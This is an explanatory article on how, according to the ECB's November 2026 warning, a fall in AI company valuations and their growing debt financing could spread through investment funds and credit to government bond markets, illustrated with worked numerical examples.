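# How a fall in AI valuations could spread to corporate credit, investment funds and government bonds, according to the ECB

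## What the ECB warned of in November 2026

The European Central Bank (ECB) is the central bank of the euro area, the European Union countries that share the euro. It sets interest rates to keep prices stable and watches the financial system for weaknesses that could hurt the wider economy. In November 2026 the ECB and its vice-president, Boris Vujčić, warned that investors had bid up the shares of artificial intelligence (AI) companies to prices that only extraordinary growth in profits would justify, and that those companies were borrowing very large sums to build data centres. If investors stopped believing in the profits, losses could spread beyond shareholders to the companies' lenders, the investment funds that own both shares and debt, and the markets in which governments borrow.

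### The speech and the Review

The ECB's *Risks and resilience in the euro area financial system* (2026) is a speech that Vujčić gave on 16 November at Frankfurt Euro Finance Week, a yearly conference for the financial industry. According to Morningstar's *ECB Urges Overhauls to Protect Financial System From AI, Government Debt* (2026), Vujčić mainly argued that European businesses should raise more of their money in markets, with a larger role for non-banks (financial firms such as investment funds, hedge funds, insurers and pension funds), and that stronger safeguards should accompany this change. Vujčić presented AI and government debt as the two threats that make the safeguards urgent. Because these threats support the speech's policy case, there is some reason to check each step of the warning, though not to dismiss it.

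Two days later the ECB published its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), a twice-yearly report on the euro area's economy, markets, banks and non-banks, with a foreword signed by Vujčić. The ECB prepares the Review with a committee of the European System of Central Banks, which consists of the ECB and the national central banks of the EU. Two of the shorter studies in the November edition cover the debt financing of AI and the bonds that big technology companies now sell in euros.

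The stated purpose is to make policymakers, the financial industry and the public aware of systemic risks, meaning risks that trouble in one place will spread until the whole system works badly. The ECB's *Financial stability* page defines a financial system as stable when it can withstand shocks and the unravelling of imbalances without severe harm to the real economy.

The ECB's staff look for outcomes that would do serious damage, including ones they may think improbable, so their warning is not a forecast of what is most likely to happen. A reader could accept the whole argument and still expect AI shares to rise next year. The foreword also contains plenty of good news: the euro area economy has been resilient, AI may raise long-term growth, and banks have ample capital and cash.

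Events can hardly prove such a warning wrong. investingLive's *ECB sounds warning on "bubble" in AI stocks* (2024) reported that the ECB had already raised the possibility of an AI-related asset price bubble in its Review of November 2024. A year later, the ECB's then vice-president described valuations that had risen further. Anyone who sold on the first warning missed those gains. An institution that warns every six months will also eventually warn shortly before a crash. It therefore makes more sense to judge the November 2026 warning by whether losses would really spread the way the ECB describes than by whether prices fall soon.

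### Shares, bonds and borrowed money

A share is part-ownership of a company. Its owner has a claim on the profit left after the company has paid its staff, suppliers, lenders and taxes, so its price depends heavily on how much profit investors expect. A company's valuation is the price investors pay for it, usually judged against its expected earnings. A repricing is a rapid change in market prices caused by investors revising their expectations.

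A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The company or government that issues it promises to make fixed payments and to repay the sum borrowed on a set date. A company must pay lenders what it owes them before shareholders receive anything, so it can lose half its market value and still pay its bondholders in full. But the bond's market price can fall long before the company misses a payment.

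A bond's yield is the annual return it offers at its current price, and it moves in the opposite direction to the price. For example, a buyer who pays €100 for a bond that will pay €103 in one year earns 3%. If similar new bonds start to offer 4%, nobody will pay €100 for the old one. Its price has to drop to about €99.04, because €99.04 plus 4% is €103.

With longer bonds the effect is larger, since the buyer is stuck with the old payments for more years. Duration measures this sensitivity. It is roughly the percentage by which a bond's price falls when its yield rises by one percentage point, which gives a simple rule:

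percentage change in price ≈ −duration × change in yield (in percentage points)

A company's bond normally yields more than a safe government bond of similar maturity because the company might fail to pay. The difference is the credit spread. Suppose a technology company's bond has a duration of 7 and yields 4.5%, made up of a 3% safe government yield and a credit spread of 1.5 points. If investors grow worried about the company and the spread widens by one point, the bond loses about 7% of its value. If the safe yield also rises by half a point, the total change is 1.5 points and the loss is about 10.5%. For moves this big, the rule slightly overstates the loss because the true relation between price and yield is a curve. Losses from the two risks the ECB warned of, AI and government debt, can therefore add up in a single bond.

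Leverage is the use of borrowed money to hold more assets than one's own funds would buy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hedge fund, a type of fund that often borrows to enlarge its bets, has €20 from its investors, borrows €80 and buys €100 of bonds. If the bonds fall by 5%, the fund holds €95 of bonds and still owes €80, so its investors have €15 left and have lost 25% of their money. The fund's assets were five times its own funds and are now more than six times. If its lenders insist on a multiple of five, it can keep only €75 of bonds and has to sell €20 worth, four times what it lost. Such sales push prices down further, which puts other leveraged funds in the same position.

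### What had changed in a year

Vujčić told the Frankfurt audience that most of the risks in the Review had been familiar for some time, but that AI and sovereign (government) debt stood out "very prominently compared to the situation a year ago". The ECB's vice-president speaks at the same conference every November, so anyone can check the comparison against the previous year's speech.

In his speech of 17 November 2025, *Financial stability in the euro area*, de Guindos (2025) named three vulnerabilities: high and concentrated market valuations, strained public finances, and companies that US tariffs might hurt. He mentioned AI in only part of one sentence, about possible shocks to the "AI-related business models" of a handful of large American technology firms, and did not mention AI companies' debt. The headline of the ECB press release that followed, *Financial stability vulnerabilities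 remain elevated* (2025), referred to tariffs. A year later, AI valuations came first in the headline of the ECB's *Risks from AI valuations, fiscal imbalances and geoeconomic tensions* (2026).

*ECB varnar* (Colliander, 2026) reports from the speech that Vujčić no longer saw the risk mainly as one of stretched share prices, as AI companies were moving from selling shares to borrowing. The hyperscalers (very large cloud companies, such as Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, that build data centres for AI) and other AI infrastructure companies had issued record volumes of debt during the year. Vujčić put the total investment of the leading US technology companies at $5.5 trillion by 2030. A company that borrows to build a data centre must repay fixed sums on fixed dates even if the data centre disappoints, whereas it has no such obligation to shareholders.

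Sovereign debt was on both years' lists of risks, and the main change was that governments' borrowing costs had risen. De Guindos spoke of fiscal trouble that "could yet test investor confidence". By November 2026 long-term government yields had reached their highest levels in two decades, according to Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026). Vujčić said yields had risen because the war between the United States and Iran had pushed up energy prices and therefore expected inflation, and because investors had grown more worried about whether governments could sustain their debts.

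The ECB reached its November position in steps. The war dominated in May 2026, when the briefing for that month's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) opened with the closure of the Strait of Hormuz and the attacks on energy infrastructure. The ECB also warned in the May edition that non-banks' shortages of cash and heavy borrowing could add to market stress, as EconoTimes' *ECB Vice-President Vujčić Ties Market Finance Push to Stronger Safeguards* (2026) recalled. In August five economists and researchers addressed the AI boom directly in a post on the ECB's blog, which TechSpot's *European Central Bank warns AI bubble burst could trigger systemic fallout* (2026) covered. They argued, in Colliander's summary, that an AI crash in the United States would spread to other countries. Although headlines often blur the difference, posts on that blog give the views of the staff who write them and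 not the ECB's official position, whereas the speech and the Review carry official weight.

The US Federal Reserve had raised similar concerns about AI and high asset prices in its own stability report a few days before the ECB's Review, according to *美联储刚示警、欧央行又补刀* (潇湘, 2026), a Chinese-language news report. The minutes of the Federal Reserve's October meeting recorded that nearly every participant had discussed the risk of disappointing returns on AI investment.

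### The warning as a chain of four premises

Put together, the speech and the Review contain an argument with four premises:

1. The valuations of AI companies could fall sharply.
2. Because these companies now finance themselves partly with debt, some of the loss would pass to their lenders.
3. The same non-banks hold the shares and the debt, and some of them may have to sell assets to raise cash.
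4. Government bond markets are already under strain.

Only the premise about valuations concerns a future event. In the foreword, the ECB wrote that current valuations depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations". Worries about financing, or competition from cheaper AI models, could upset those expectations, according to the summary in The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026). Because a few American technology companies make up so much of the stock market, ordinary investors would find a fall harder to avoid. The ECB claims only that a great deal depends on these expectations, which may still prove correct.

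The borrowing itself is not in dispute. *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports an ECB figure of more than $4 trillion for large technology companies' commitments outside their own accounts, on top of the debt in those accounts. How much lenders would lose is much less certain. Shareholders absorb losses first, and a highly profitable hyperscaler could go through a severe fall in its share price without missing a payment. A young company that can repay only if AI succeeds is at greater risk of default. Even without a default, lenders to both could see the market price of their holdings fall, as the calculation with spreads and duration above shows.

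Investment funds have increased their holdings of both AI shares and AI bonds, Colliander reported, so one piece of bad news can lower the value of both. Vujčić said a change in the "AI narrative" could set off an abrupt repricing, after which investors might ask for their money back and funds may have to make forced sales, selling at any price to raise cash at once. A fund with enough cash, or one whose investors stay calm, would not have to sell.

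Strain in government bond markets does not follow from the other three premises. Yields would be high even without AI investment, and this part of the argument describes the conditions in which an AI repricing would occur. The ECB observed that the holders of euro area government bonds increasingly include investors who react quickly to news and use leverage. It also found that these markets were still working in an orderly way, so "strain" here means high yields and owners who are more likely to sell quickly. Vujčić asked whether AI companies' borrowing might also compete with governments for the same savings and push up costs for both.

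According to Colliander, Vujčić also said that the risks from AI, sovereign debt and non-banks could strike together, and that losses and cash shortages could then spread from market to market. The leveraged fund from the earlier illustration shows why the timing matters. Suppose half of its €100 is in AI companies' bonds and half in government bonds. If the AI bonds fall by 10%, the fund loses €5 and has to sell €20 of assets, but it can sell government bonds, which have kept their value. If government bonds have also fallen by 10%, the fund has lost €10, half of its own money, and has to sell €40 of assets, all of which have fallen in value.

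The risks could easily coincide because they share a cause, rising interest rates. Higher rates push down government bond prices, make data centres more expensive to finance, and reduce what investors will pay today for profits many years away. The ECB noted in the Review that major central banks were already tightening policy and that markets expected further rate increases. The risks might be less likely to coincide in a slump that began with bad news about AI, because it could lower interest rates and raise government bond prices.

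### Three ways a loss can spread

A transmission channel is a way that a loss in one market causes losses or cash shortages in another. The ECB's argument involves three broad kinds of channel, which news reports tend not to distinguish. A hypothetical machine-tool maker in Stuttgart can illustrate them. It has nothing to do with AI and has sold a bond to pay for a new factory.

The simplest channel is direct holdings, where an investor owns AI shares or bonds that lose value. Euro area households have about €440 billion in American technology shares, according to an ECB calculation that Colliander cited, so a fall of 30% (an invented figure) would cost them around €130 billion. Euro area investors also own AI companies' debt, which those companies increasingly sell in euros. Such losses can be painful, but they cannot exceed what the investors put in, and they do not make the machine-tool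 maker's bond any less sound.

Losses on AI can spread to the Stuttgart company through investment funds that own both AI bonds and the company's bond. When such a fund loses money on AI and its investors withdraw, it sells whatever it can sell quickly, which may well be the Stuttgart bond. The price of that bond drops and its yield rises, although nothing about the company has changed, and the company will probably have to pay more the next time it borrows. The damage can go far beyond the original exposure because it depends on what else the owners of AI assets own and how badly they need cash. De Guindos described this danger in 2025, without AI as the specific trigger, when he warned that funds short of cash and highly leveraged hedge funds could amplify a market fall through fire sales.

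The ECB wrote in the foreword that a correction in AI assets would probably not hit banks hard through their own holdings, but could still affect them through their close links with non-banks. According to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026), the ECB thought those links could both spread and amplify a shock. Counting only the AI shares and bonds on banks' books would therefore miss the risk that worries the ECB.

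A loss of confidence can hurt borrowers that hold no AI assets and share no investors with AI companies. When lenders see large losses but do not know who has suffered them, they charge all borrowers more or stop lending until things are clearer. The Stuttgart company may then be unable to borrow at its old rate even if no fund has sold its bond. Opacity makes this worse, and the ECB described AI financing as opaque, partly because AI companies own stakes in and buy from one another. Governments can suffer in the same way. De Guindos warned in 2025 that stress in one major economy's bond market could lead investors to reassess sovereign risk elsewhere, including in the euro area.

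In a real crisis, losses on direct holdings, forced sales and a loss of confidence would overlap, and it would be hard to say afterwards which had done the most harm. Before a crisis, supervisors can add up direct holdings from ownership records and roughly estimate forced sales from the cash and debts that funds report. They have no comparable way to measure a loss of confidence, so an estimate of the total damage based only on holdings and sales could be much too low.

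## How a fall in AI share prices could begin, and who would lose first

The ECB's warning starts with a sharp fall in AI shares, which could happen even if the technology works. Much of the price of these shares reflects profits that investors expect a decade or more from now, so a modest change in those expectations can greatly reduce today's price.

### Why high valuations are fragile

Economists often value a share by adding up all the payouts its owner can expect, counting each one for less the longer the owner has to wait for it. If payouts grow at a steady rate for ever, the sum reduces to a short formula:

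price = next year's payout / (required return − growth)

The required return is the annual return investors demand for holding the share. It is the yield on a safe government bond plus a risk premium, the extra return that compensates investors for the chance of losing money. The table illustrates the formula using invented numbers for two companies.

| | Fast-growing company | Slow-growing company |
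|---|---|---|
| Next year's payout | €2 | €6 |
| Required return | 8% | 8% |
| Expected growth | 6% | 2% |
| Price | €100 | €100 |
| Price if expected growth is half a point lower | €80 | €92.31 |
| Price if the required return is also half a point higher | €66.67 | €85.71 |

Both shares cost €100, but if expected growth falls by half a percentage point, the fast-growing company's share loses 20% of its price and the other loses less than 8%. The fast-growing company's required return exceeds its growth rate by only two points, so losing half a point of growth widens that gap by a quarter. A half-point rise in interest rates would have the same effect on both prices.

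No company can grow faster than the economy for ever, and the formula breaks down once growth reaches the required return. A more realistic calculation assumes that rapid growth ends. Suppose a company will pay €1 next year, its payouts will grow by 25% a year for ten years and by 4% a year after that, and investors require a 9% return. The share is then worth about €84, of which about €65 comes from payouts after the tenth year. If investors come to expect seven years of 25% growth instead of ten, the share's value falls by 36%, to about €53.

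US shares are expensive by historical standards. *The AI boom*, the August post on the ECB's blog (Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues, 2026), uses the cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio (CAPE), which divides share prices by average inflation-adjusted earnings over the previous ten years. For the 500 leading US-listed companies, the ratio was close to its historical peak. Euro area valuations had risen less.

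The authors argued that a correction is likely whether or not investors are rational. For the case in which they are, the authors drew on research by the economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi on earlier technological revolutions. This argument has two parts, and the formula helps explain both.

Uncertainty about growth can itself raise a share's price. Suppose investors think the payouts of the fast-growing company in the table will grow at either 5% or 7%, with equal odds. The share would be worth €66.67 in the bad case and €200 in the good one, or about €133 on average. If they later learn that growth will be 6%, the average of what they had expected, the price falls by a quarter to €100. This can happen without anyone having made a mistake, because the earlier price included the chance of 7% growth, which has now been ruled out.

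The other part concerns the risk premium. While a new technology is small, its failure would hurt only the companies that bet on it, and an investor can offset that risk by owning other shares. Once the whole economy depends on the technology, owning other shares no longer helps much, so investors demand a higher return. If the company's payout turns out 20% higher than expected, at €2.40, but the required return rises from 8% to 9%, the price is €2.40 divided by 0.03, or €80. Shareholders lose a fifth of their money even though the technology succeeded and profits beat expectations.

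Andersson and colleagues present both a rational and a behavioural view. In the behavioural view, overconfident investors push prices above what profits could justify, and the later fall can be steeper.

This is a decent reason to expect a correction at some point, but it doesn't help much in predicting when. The paper's precedents (railways, electricity and radio, and the internet) are all technologies famous for their busts, and the paper acknowledged that such patterns can be identified only in hindsight. It also accepted that prices could end up well above today's even after a correction. If AI shares doubled and then fell by 40%, someone who bought before the doubling would still be 20% ahead.

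### What could set off a fall

The ECB named three kinds of news about AI that could make investors revise their expectations: disappointing adoption, doubts about financing and competition from cheaper models.

The ECB wrote in the November Review that market sentiment could turn if news about the "rate and form" of AI adoption disappoints. Even rapid adoption could disappoint, because share prices already reflect an expectation of it. Companies might also use AI widely but pay little for it, or the gains might go to users rather than suppliers. A year earlier, the November 2025 Review, as quoted by Investment Executive, had also said that sentiment could "shift abruptly" on disappointing adoption news.

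A cloud company's spending on a data centre is revenue for the companies that make chips, cooling systems and power equipment. If investors become reluctant to fund construction, those suppliers lose sales even if AI use doesn't fall. The ECB added that circular financing, in which a supplier funds a customer that then commits to buy the supplier's products, makes it hard to tell how much demand would exist without such deals. A ten-year projection based on this year's chip sales may therefore include some sales that the chip makers funded themselves.

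Something like the third trigger occurred in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones and, by the company's account, had cost far less to train. If good models needed fewer chips, chip makers would earn less. On 27 January shares in Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, fell by about 17%, a loss of nearly $600 billion in one day. Nvidia had reported no bad results, and investors had only changed their expectations of its earnings in later years. The shares passed their earlier peak within six months because the big cloud companies kept raising their spending. The episode supports the ECB's view that AI shares can reprice abruptly, but it also shows that such a fall may reverse without spreading beyond the stock market, particularly when it is over quickly.

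A rise in interest rates could also start a fall. The Bundesbank's *Financial markets* (2026), the German central bank's market report for August, found that long-term government bond yields rose between early April and mid-August, partly because investors wanted a larger term premium. This is the extra return for tying up money for many years. Other things equal, higher yields raise the return investors require from shares, which should have lowered the price of AI shares.

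Yet US valuations were still near their peak in August. When the required return rises from 8% to 8.5%, the fast-growing company in the table stays at €100 only if investors expect growth of 6.5% instead of 6%, or accept a smaller risk premium. If something similar happened with real AI shares, investors had become more optimistic or less cautious while safe investments were offering higher returns, and either change would leave more room for disappointment.

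There were smaller falls during 2026 too. The Star's *Analysis-AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026) reported at the start of July that AI valuations had fallen in recent weeks, and the ECB's foreword in November mentioned recent volatility. Neither episode became the kind of crisis the ECB has in mind. The Star also cited an estimate by the economist Torsten Slok that spending on AI's building blocks had added a percentage point to US GDP. If so, a collapse in that spending would weaken the wider economy and so reduce profits outside the technology sector too.

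### Concentration and index funds

A stock index tracks the combined value of a list of shares. Most big indices weight each company by its market value, so a company worth ten times as much as another has ten times the weight. Market concentration is how much of the total value comes from a few companies.

The effect of a fall in one group of shares is the group's weight multiplied by the size of the fall. Suppose, for illustration, that AI companies make up 35% of an index and fall by 40%:

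0.35 × 40% = 14%

If AI companies make up 35% of an index and their shares fall by 40%, the index loses 14% even if no other share moves. If nervous investors then push the other 65% of the index down by 10%, that adds 6.5 points and brings the loss to 20.5%. In an index where the same AI companies made up only 5%, the 40% fall in their shares would lower the index by 2%.

An index fund, also called a passive fund, buys every share in an index in proportion to its weight. Nobody at the fund judges whether a share is worth its price, which keeps fees low. A person who puts €10,000 into a fund tracking the index in the example therefore buys €3,500 of AI shares, probably without thinking of it as a bet on AI. After the fall, the investment is worth €8,600. The saver bears the loss at once because the fund's price follows the prices of its shares.

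A fund's name can hide this concentration. Andersson and colleagues pointed to the weight of the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) in global indices such as the MSCI World, which covers companies across the developed world. A saver in Lyon who chooses a world fund to avoid depending on any one country or industry still has a lot of money in seven American companies.

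An index fund does not have to sell a share when its price falls, because the share's weight in the index falls too. In the example, the fund's AI shares fall from €35 to €21 and the whole fund from €100 to €86, so AI's weight drops from 35% to about 24% without any trades. The fund has to sell only if savers withdraw their money, and then it sells some of every holding, including companies unconnected with AI.

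### Large listings

The November Review contained a special feature on initial public offerings (IPOs), or listings, in which very large companies sell shares to the public for the first time. The title of Scommegna (2026), *Financial stability risks from large IPOs, equity issuance and passive investing*, indicates that the ECB treated the new listings and the growth of index funds as parts of one problem. Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026) summarised the Review's warning that a wave of large listings could be a sign of late-cycle exuberance, the overconfidence that tends to come near the end of a boom.

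The reasoning behind that sign is that founders and early investors know their company better than anyone, can choose when to sell, and prefer to sell when prices are high. Listings therefore bunch together at those times. They also add to the supply of shares, and buyers often sell other shares to pay for the new ones.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot, was about to list in the week of Vujčić's speech. It could raise up to $64.4 billion at a valuation of between $1.3 trillion and $1.4 trillion, according to The Brussels Times' *The rush towards AI could prove costly for investors, ECB warns* (2026). At those figures, new investors would buy only about 5% of the company. Existing owners would hold the other 95%, worth more than $1.2 trillion at the listing price, although new investors would have paid that price only for the shares they bought.

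Insiders usually have to wait some months after a listing before they can sell their shares. When this lock-up ends, the number of shares for sale can jump. If the owners of 95% of a company sold a tenth of their holdings, they would put 9.5% of the company on the market, nearly twice the 5% sold at the listing.

The big index providers generally base a company's weight on only the shares that the public can trade. When a large new company joins an index, funds that track the index must buy its shares, whatever the price, and sell a little of everything else to pay for them. As lock-ups end and more shares become tradable, the company's weight rises and the funds buy again. Ordinary savers may thus end up buying some of the shares that insiders sell. This makes the company easier to list and its price easier to sustain for a while, but it also moves the risk of a later fall from a few wealthy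 investors to millions of small ones.

The wave of new listings can look more or less worrying depending on whether it is compared with the stock market or with the economy. Portfolio Adviser's *2026 AI mega-IPOs* put the expected supply of new shares at only about 1% of the total value of the US stock market, below the long-term average, and concluded that the listings alone were unlikely to strain the market. Comparing the same listings with US GDP, the economy's yearly output, can make them look much more alarming. Suppose the stock market is worth 1.5 times GDP in one boom and 2.2 times in another, and new listings equal 1% of the market in both. The listings would then equal 1.5% of GDP in the first boom and 2.2% in the second, almost half as much again.

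Comparing the new listings with the stock market's total value is the better way to judge whether investors can absorb the new shares, because most of the money comes from people who already own shares. It is a poor way to judge exuberance, because if share prices are too high, the market's total value is too high as well, and the listings look small partly because other shares are overpriced. Comparing the listings with GDP avoids that problem, but American companies now earn more of their profits abroad than they once did, so their value depends less on the size of the US economy.

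Barclays, which like other investment banks earns fees from arranging listings, also argued that the market is deep enough to absorb the new shares. It conceded that share buybacks may offset less of the new supply than in the past, and that the end of lock-ups will add to that supply.

The listings ought to reassure the ECB in one respect. Vujčić's main worry was the move from funding with shares to funding with debt, and a company that raises $60 billion by selling shares does not have to borrow it. More of any loss would then fall on shareholders and less on lenders, although the buyers of the shares may still be making a bad investment.

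### How good the dotcom comparison is

Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia are among the most profitable companies in history, which makes them much less likely to go bankrupt but does less to protect their share prices. Their profits are the usual objection to comparing AI with the dotcom bubble, the boom in internet shares in the late 1990s that ended in a crash from 2000, because many dotcom companies had no profits and hardly any sales. But Cisco, which sold the equipment that carried internet traffic, was profitable in 2000 and still lost more than four-fifths of its market value by late 2002.

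Strong profit growth weakens the evidence from the CAPE ratio. Because the ratio averages ten years of earnings, it makes companies whose profits have grown fast look more expensive. A share that costs 25 times this year's earnings has a CAPE of about 28 if earnings have grown by 3% a year for a decade, but about 43 if they have grown by 15% a year. Some of the resemblance between 2026 and 2000 on this measure could therefore come from a decade of rapid profit growth at the big technology companies.

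But some of those profits come from the boom itself. Suppose a cloud company buys €60 billion of chips and expects them to last six years. The chip maker records €60 billion of sales immediately, while the cloud company normally spreads the cost over the six years and records only €10 billion in the first. Together, the two companies look much more profitable during the building phase than they will later, when orders slow and the remaining €50 billion of cost still has to be recorded. AI companies do have better fundamentals than the dotcoms had, but partly because of spending that may prove unwise.

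### How the loss would reach Europe

Euro area investors doubled their total holdings of shares over ten years and quadrupled their holdings of US shares, according to *Drivers of investor behaviour in highly valued equity markets* (Baudino, Bosio and colleagues, 2026), a study in the ECB's May Review. The proportion of their share portfolios held in US shares therefore roughly doubled. Some of this increase came from purchases and some from rising prices. Investment funds are the largest holders.

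ECB staff calculated in the August blog post that euro area households hold around €440 billion of US technology shares. Andersson and colleagues traced the shares held by funds to the funds' owners, so the figure includes people who have never bought a US share directly. The news report *AI market correction is coming, ECB blog predicts* applied the figure to the Magnificent Seven alone. The exact scope is uncertain because the post's text refers to "US technology equities", while the chart's heading describes exposure to the seven. The chart also uses market values from the third quarter of 2025 and omits savers' purchases and price changes in the year before the ECB's November warning. According to the news report, insurers and pension funds together have about as much at stake as households.

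Exchange rates could make the loss larger or smaller for euro area savers, because these shares are priced in dollars. The ECB warned in its November 2025 Review that "disorderly currency swings" could follow if investors reassessed the riskiness of American assets, as they had in the tariff turmoil of April that year. If US shares fall by 30% and the dollar loses 10% against the euro, a European holder loses 37% in euros (0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63). In many past crises investors bought dollars, and the dollar's rise reduced Europeans' losses, but that might not happen in an American AI crash.

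The direct damage to the economy would probably be modest. If households lost the €130 billion in the earlier illustration and cut their spending by 3 cents for every euro lost (an invented but not unreasonable figure), they would spend about €4 billion less, in an economy that produces more than €15 trillion a year. That alone would not cause a recession, although the effect on some savers, such as people close to retirement with most of their money in one world fund, could be severe.

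Household losses alone were therefore not enough to support Andersson and colleagues' conclusion that a fall in US share prices would become a European problem. They also argued that funds might have to sell other assets to repay savers who withdraw, that US and euro area share prices have historically been closely correlated, and that a fall could spread to confidence, financing conditions and hiring.

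European and American share prices are correlated, but they have often fallen together because the same shock hit both, as the pandemic did in 2020. They also fell together after 2000, but Europe had then had its own telecoms boom. The ECB describes Europe in 2026 as much calmer. Its stock markets consist mostly of "old economy" companies, price-to-earnings ratios are considerably lower than in the United States, and the ECB found no sign of exuberance in digital services. Shares in a bank or a food company in Milan have less far to fall if AI disappoints. European shares would very likely drop in the first days of an American crash, but whether they stayed down would depend on how much damage reached credit and the wider economy.

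It would also depend on what governments and central banks could do. After the dotcom crash, the US Federal Reserve cut its interest rate from 6.5% to 1% in two and a half years. Andersson and colleagues judged that policymakers now have markedly less room to cut rates or increase public spending. In the formula, a lower required return can offset lower growth, so the share price does not change if both fall by one percentage point. A central bank that is still fighting inflation when AI shares fall may be unable to provide that offset by cutting rates.

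## Why borrowing turns a share-price fall into a credit loss

A company's shareholders absorb its losses before its lenders do. Lenders begin to lose money only when the company's assets are worth less than its debts, and the more it has borrowed, the smaller the fall in asset value needed to reach that point. The table compares two invented firms with the same assets but different debts. Equity is the shareholders' stake, equal to assets minus debt.

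| | Low-debt firm | High-debt firm |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 100 |
| Debt | 20 | 60 |
| Equity | 80 | 40 |
| Equity after assets fall by 30 | 50 (down 37.5%) | 10 (down 75%) |
| Equity after assets fall by 45 | 35 (down 56%) | 0 (down 100%) |
| Lenders' loss after assets fall by 45 | 0 | 5 |

A fall of 30 costs both groups of shareholders the same amount of money, but it takes twice as large a share of what the high-debt firm's shareholders had. The general rule is:

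percentage loss of equity = percentage loss of assets × (assets / equity)

The multiplier is 1.25 for the low-debt firm and 2.5 for the high-debt firm. If its assets fall by 45, the high-debt firm has 55 left to repay debts of 60, so its lenders get back about 92 cents per euro. The low-debt firm's lenders lose nothing unless its assets fall by more than 80.

Secured lenders have first claim on particular assets, such as a building or a stock of chips. If they had provided 30 of the 60 that the high-debt firm borrowed, they would probably get all their money back. The remaining lenders would bear the whole shortfall of 5 and lose about 17% of what they had lent. A lender therefore needs to know what a company has already pledged to others. According to *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (Constantin, 2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a Basel institution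 that serves central banks, said in its June annual report that poorly disclosed pledging of assets was a risk of the AI boom.

"Assets" in the table means what the business is worth, including the profits people expect from it, not the figure in its accounts. Bad news about future AI profits lowers that worth, so the shares and the debt lose value at the same time.

### Why bonds lose value before anyone defaults

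Suppose the high-debt firm's assets are equally likely to gain or lose 20 in value over the next year, and ignore interest. If the assets are worth 100 today, they will be worth 120 or 80, and lenders will collect their 60 either way. If the assets have already fallen to 70, they will be worth 90 or 50. Lenders will collect 60 in the good case but only 50 in the bad one, so the debt is now worth 55 on average.

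The debt has lost about 8% of its value, although the firm has missed no payments and its assets are still worth more than its debts. An investor who buys the debt at 55 will earn 9% if the firm survives. That extra return is the credit spread, which was zero before the fall.

Lenders never collect more than the 60 they are owed, however well the firm does, so a wider range of outcomes can only hurt them. Uncertainty about growth can raise a company's share price, as the previous section explained, but it lowers the price of the company's bonds.

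A credit loss can come from a missed payment, in which case it is usually permanent, or from a fall in the debt's market price, which may reverse. If the price falls but the borrower keeps paying, an investor who holds the debt until it matures is still repaid in full, but a fund that has to value its holdings every day, or sell some of them, takes the loss immediately. For the strongest AI borrowers, the ECB's argument depends almost entirely on lower market prices.

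A fall in share prices can also weaken a company directly. If a company plans to raise €10 billion by selling shares and the price halves, it has to sell twice as many. Its owners may refuse, and it then has to borrow the money or stop building. This matters far more to a company that needs new investors every year than to one that can fund itself from its profits.

The people who buy the shares may have borrowed too. At the ECB's annual forum in Sintra, Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) said he was most worried about "leverage by the borrowers" and "leverage by the investors", the trade news site ChannelNews reported. The effects of the two kinds of leverage multiply. An investor might borrow €50 to buy €100 of shares in the high-debt firm. If the firm's assets then fall by 30%, the shares fall by 75% to €25, but the investor still owes €50. The investor's lender is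 €25 short, even though the firm can still pay all its debts.

### How much the AI companies are borrowing

The big technology companies used to pay for their investment out of profits. *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish account of the November Review, reports that free cash flow turned negative for most hyperscalers in 2026. This means they spent more on investment than the cash their business brought in, and they have to find the difference elsewhere.

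*The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga, 2026), Box 3 of the Review, finds that AI companies now rely on bonds, on debts that other entities owe but the companies service, and on money from their own suppliers. It raises as much concern about where the debt sits as about its size. It compares the speed of the move into debt with the dotcom and subprime booms, though the ECB does not call AI a bubble.

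Published figures for the borrowing differ widely because they cover different things:

- Hyperscalers had sold more than $200 billion of bonds in the US market alone in 2026, Colliander reported from the Review. That put them in competition with financial companies for the place of largest issuers.
- Hyperscalers will sell more than $305 billion of bonds worldwide over the full year, about 8% of all investment-grade issuance, on the Bank of England's estimate in EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Investment-grade bonds are those that rating agencies consider fairly safe.
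- All borrowers connected with advanced computing had issued more than $680 billion of debt by October, against $130 billion in the whole of 2023. This is the US Federal Reserve's count, from Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*.

The Federal Reserve also found that advanced computing's share of investment-grade borrowing by non-financial companies rose from less than 6% in 2023 to about 31% in 2026. It estimated that outstanding public debt tied to advanced computing exceeded $1.1 trillion, and said private loans make the total harder to measure.

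In his Frankfurt speech, Vujčić put total investment by leading US technology companies by 2030 at $5.5 trillion, Morningstar reported. How much of that the companies borrow depends on their profits and on how many shares they sell. Each tenth of the total that they cannot cover in those ways adds $550 billion of borrowing, equal to about half of all the public debt tied to advanced computing in October.

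Repayment depends on profits the companies have yet to earn. In a letter of 6 November, the ECB's president, Christine Lagarde (2026), wrote that analysts expected earnings per share in the S&P 500's technology sector to grow by around 45% a year over the next three to five years. At that rate, earnings would triple in three years and rise more than sixfold in five.

### Ordinary bonds

When a hyperscaler sells a bond in its own name, the whole company is liable for repaying it. Shareholders lose money first, and bondholders lose money only if the company's assets and earnings can't cover what it owes. The amount, interest and market price of the bond are public, which makes this the easiest kind of AI debt for outsiders to assess.

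Outsiders find it harder to judge how long the assets bought with the borrowed money will keep earning. According to Colliander, the ECB pointed out that the debts run longer than the useful life of much of what they pay for, especially advanced chips. Suppose a company borrows €100 for ten years to buy chips that are useful for five. After five years it still owes the €100 and needs new chips. Unless the old chips earned enough to pay for their replacements, the company has to borrow another €100. It then owes €200 but has only €100 of working equipment.

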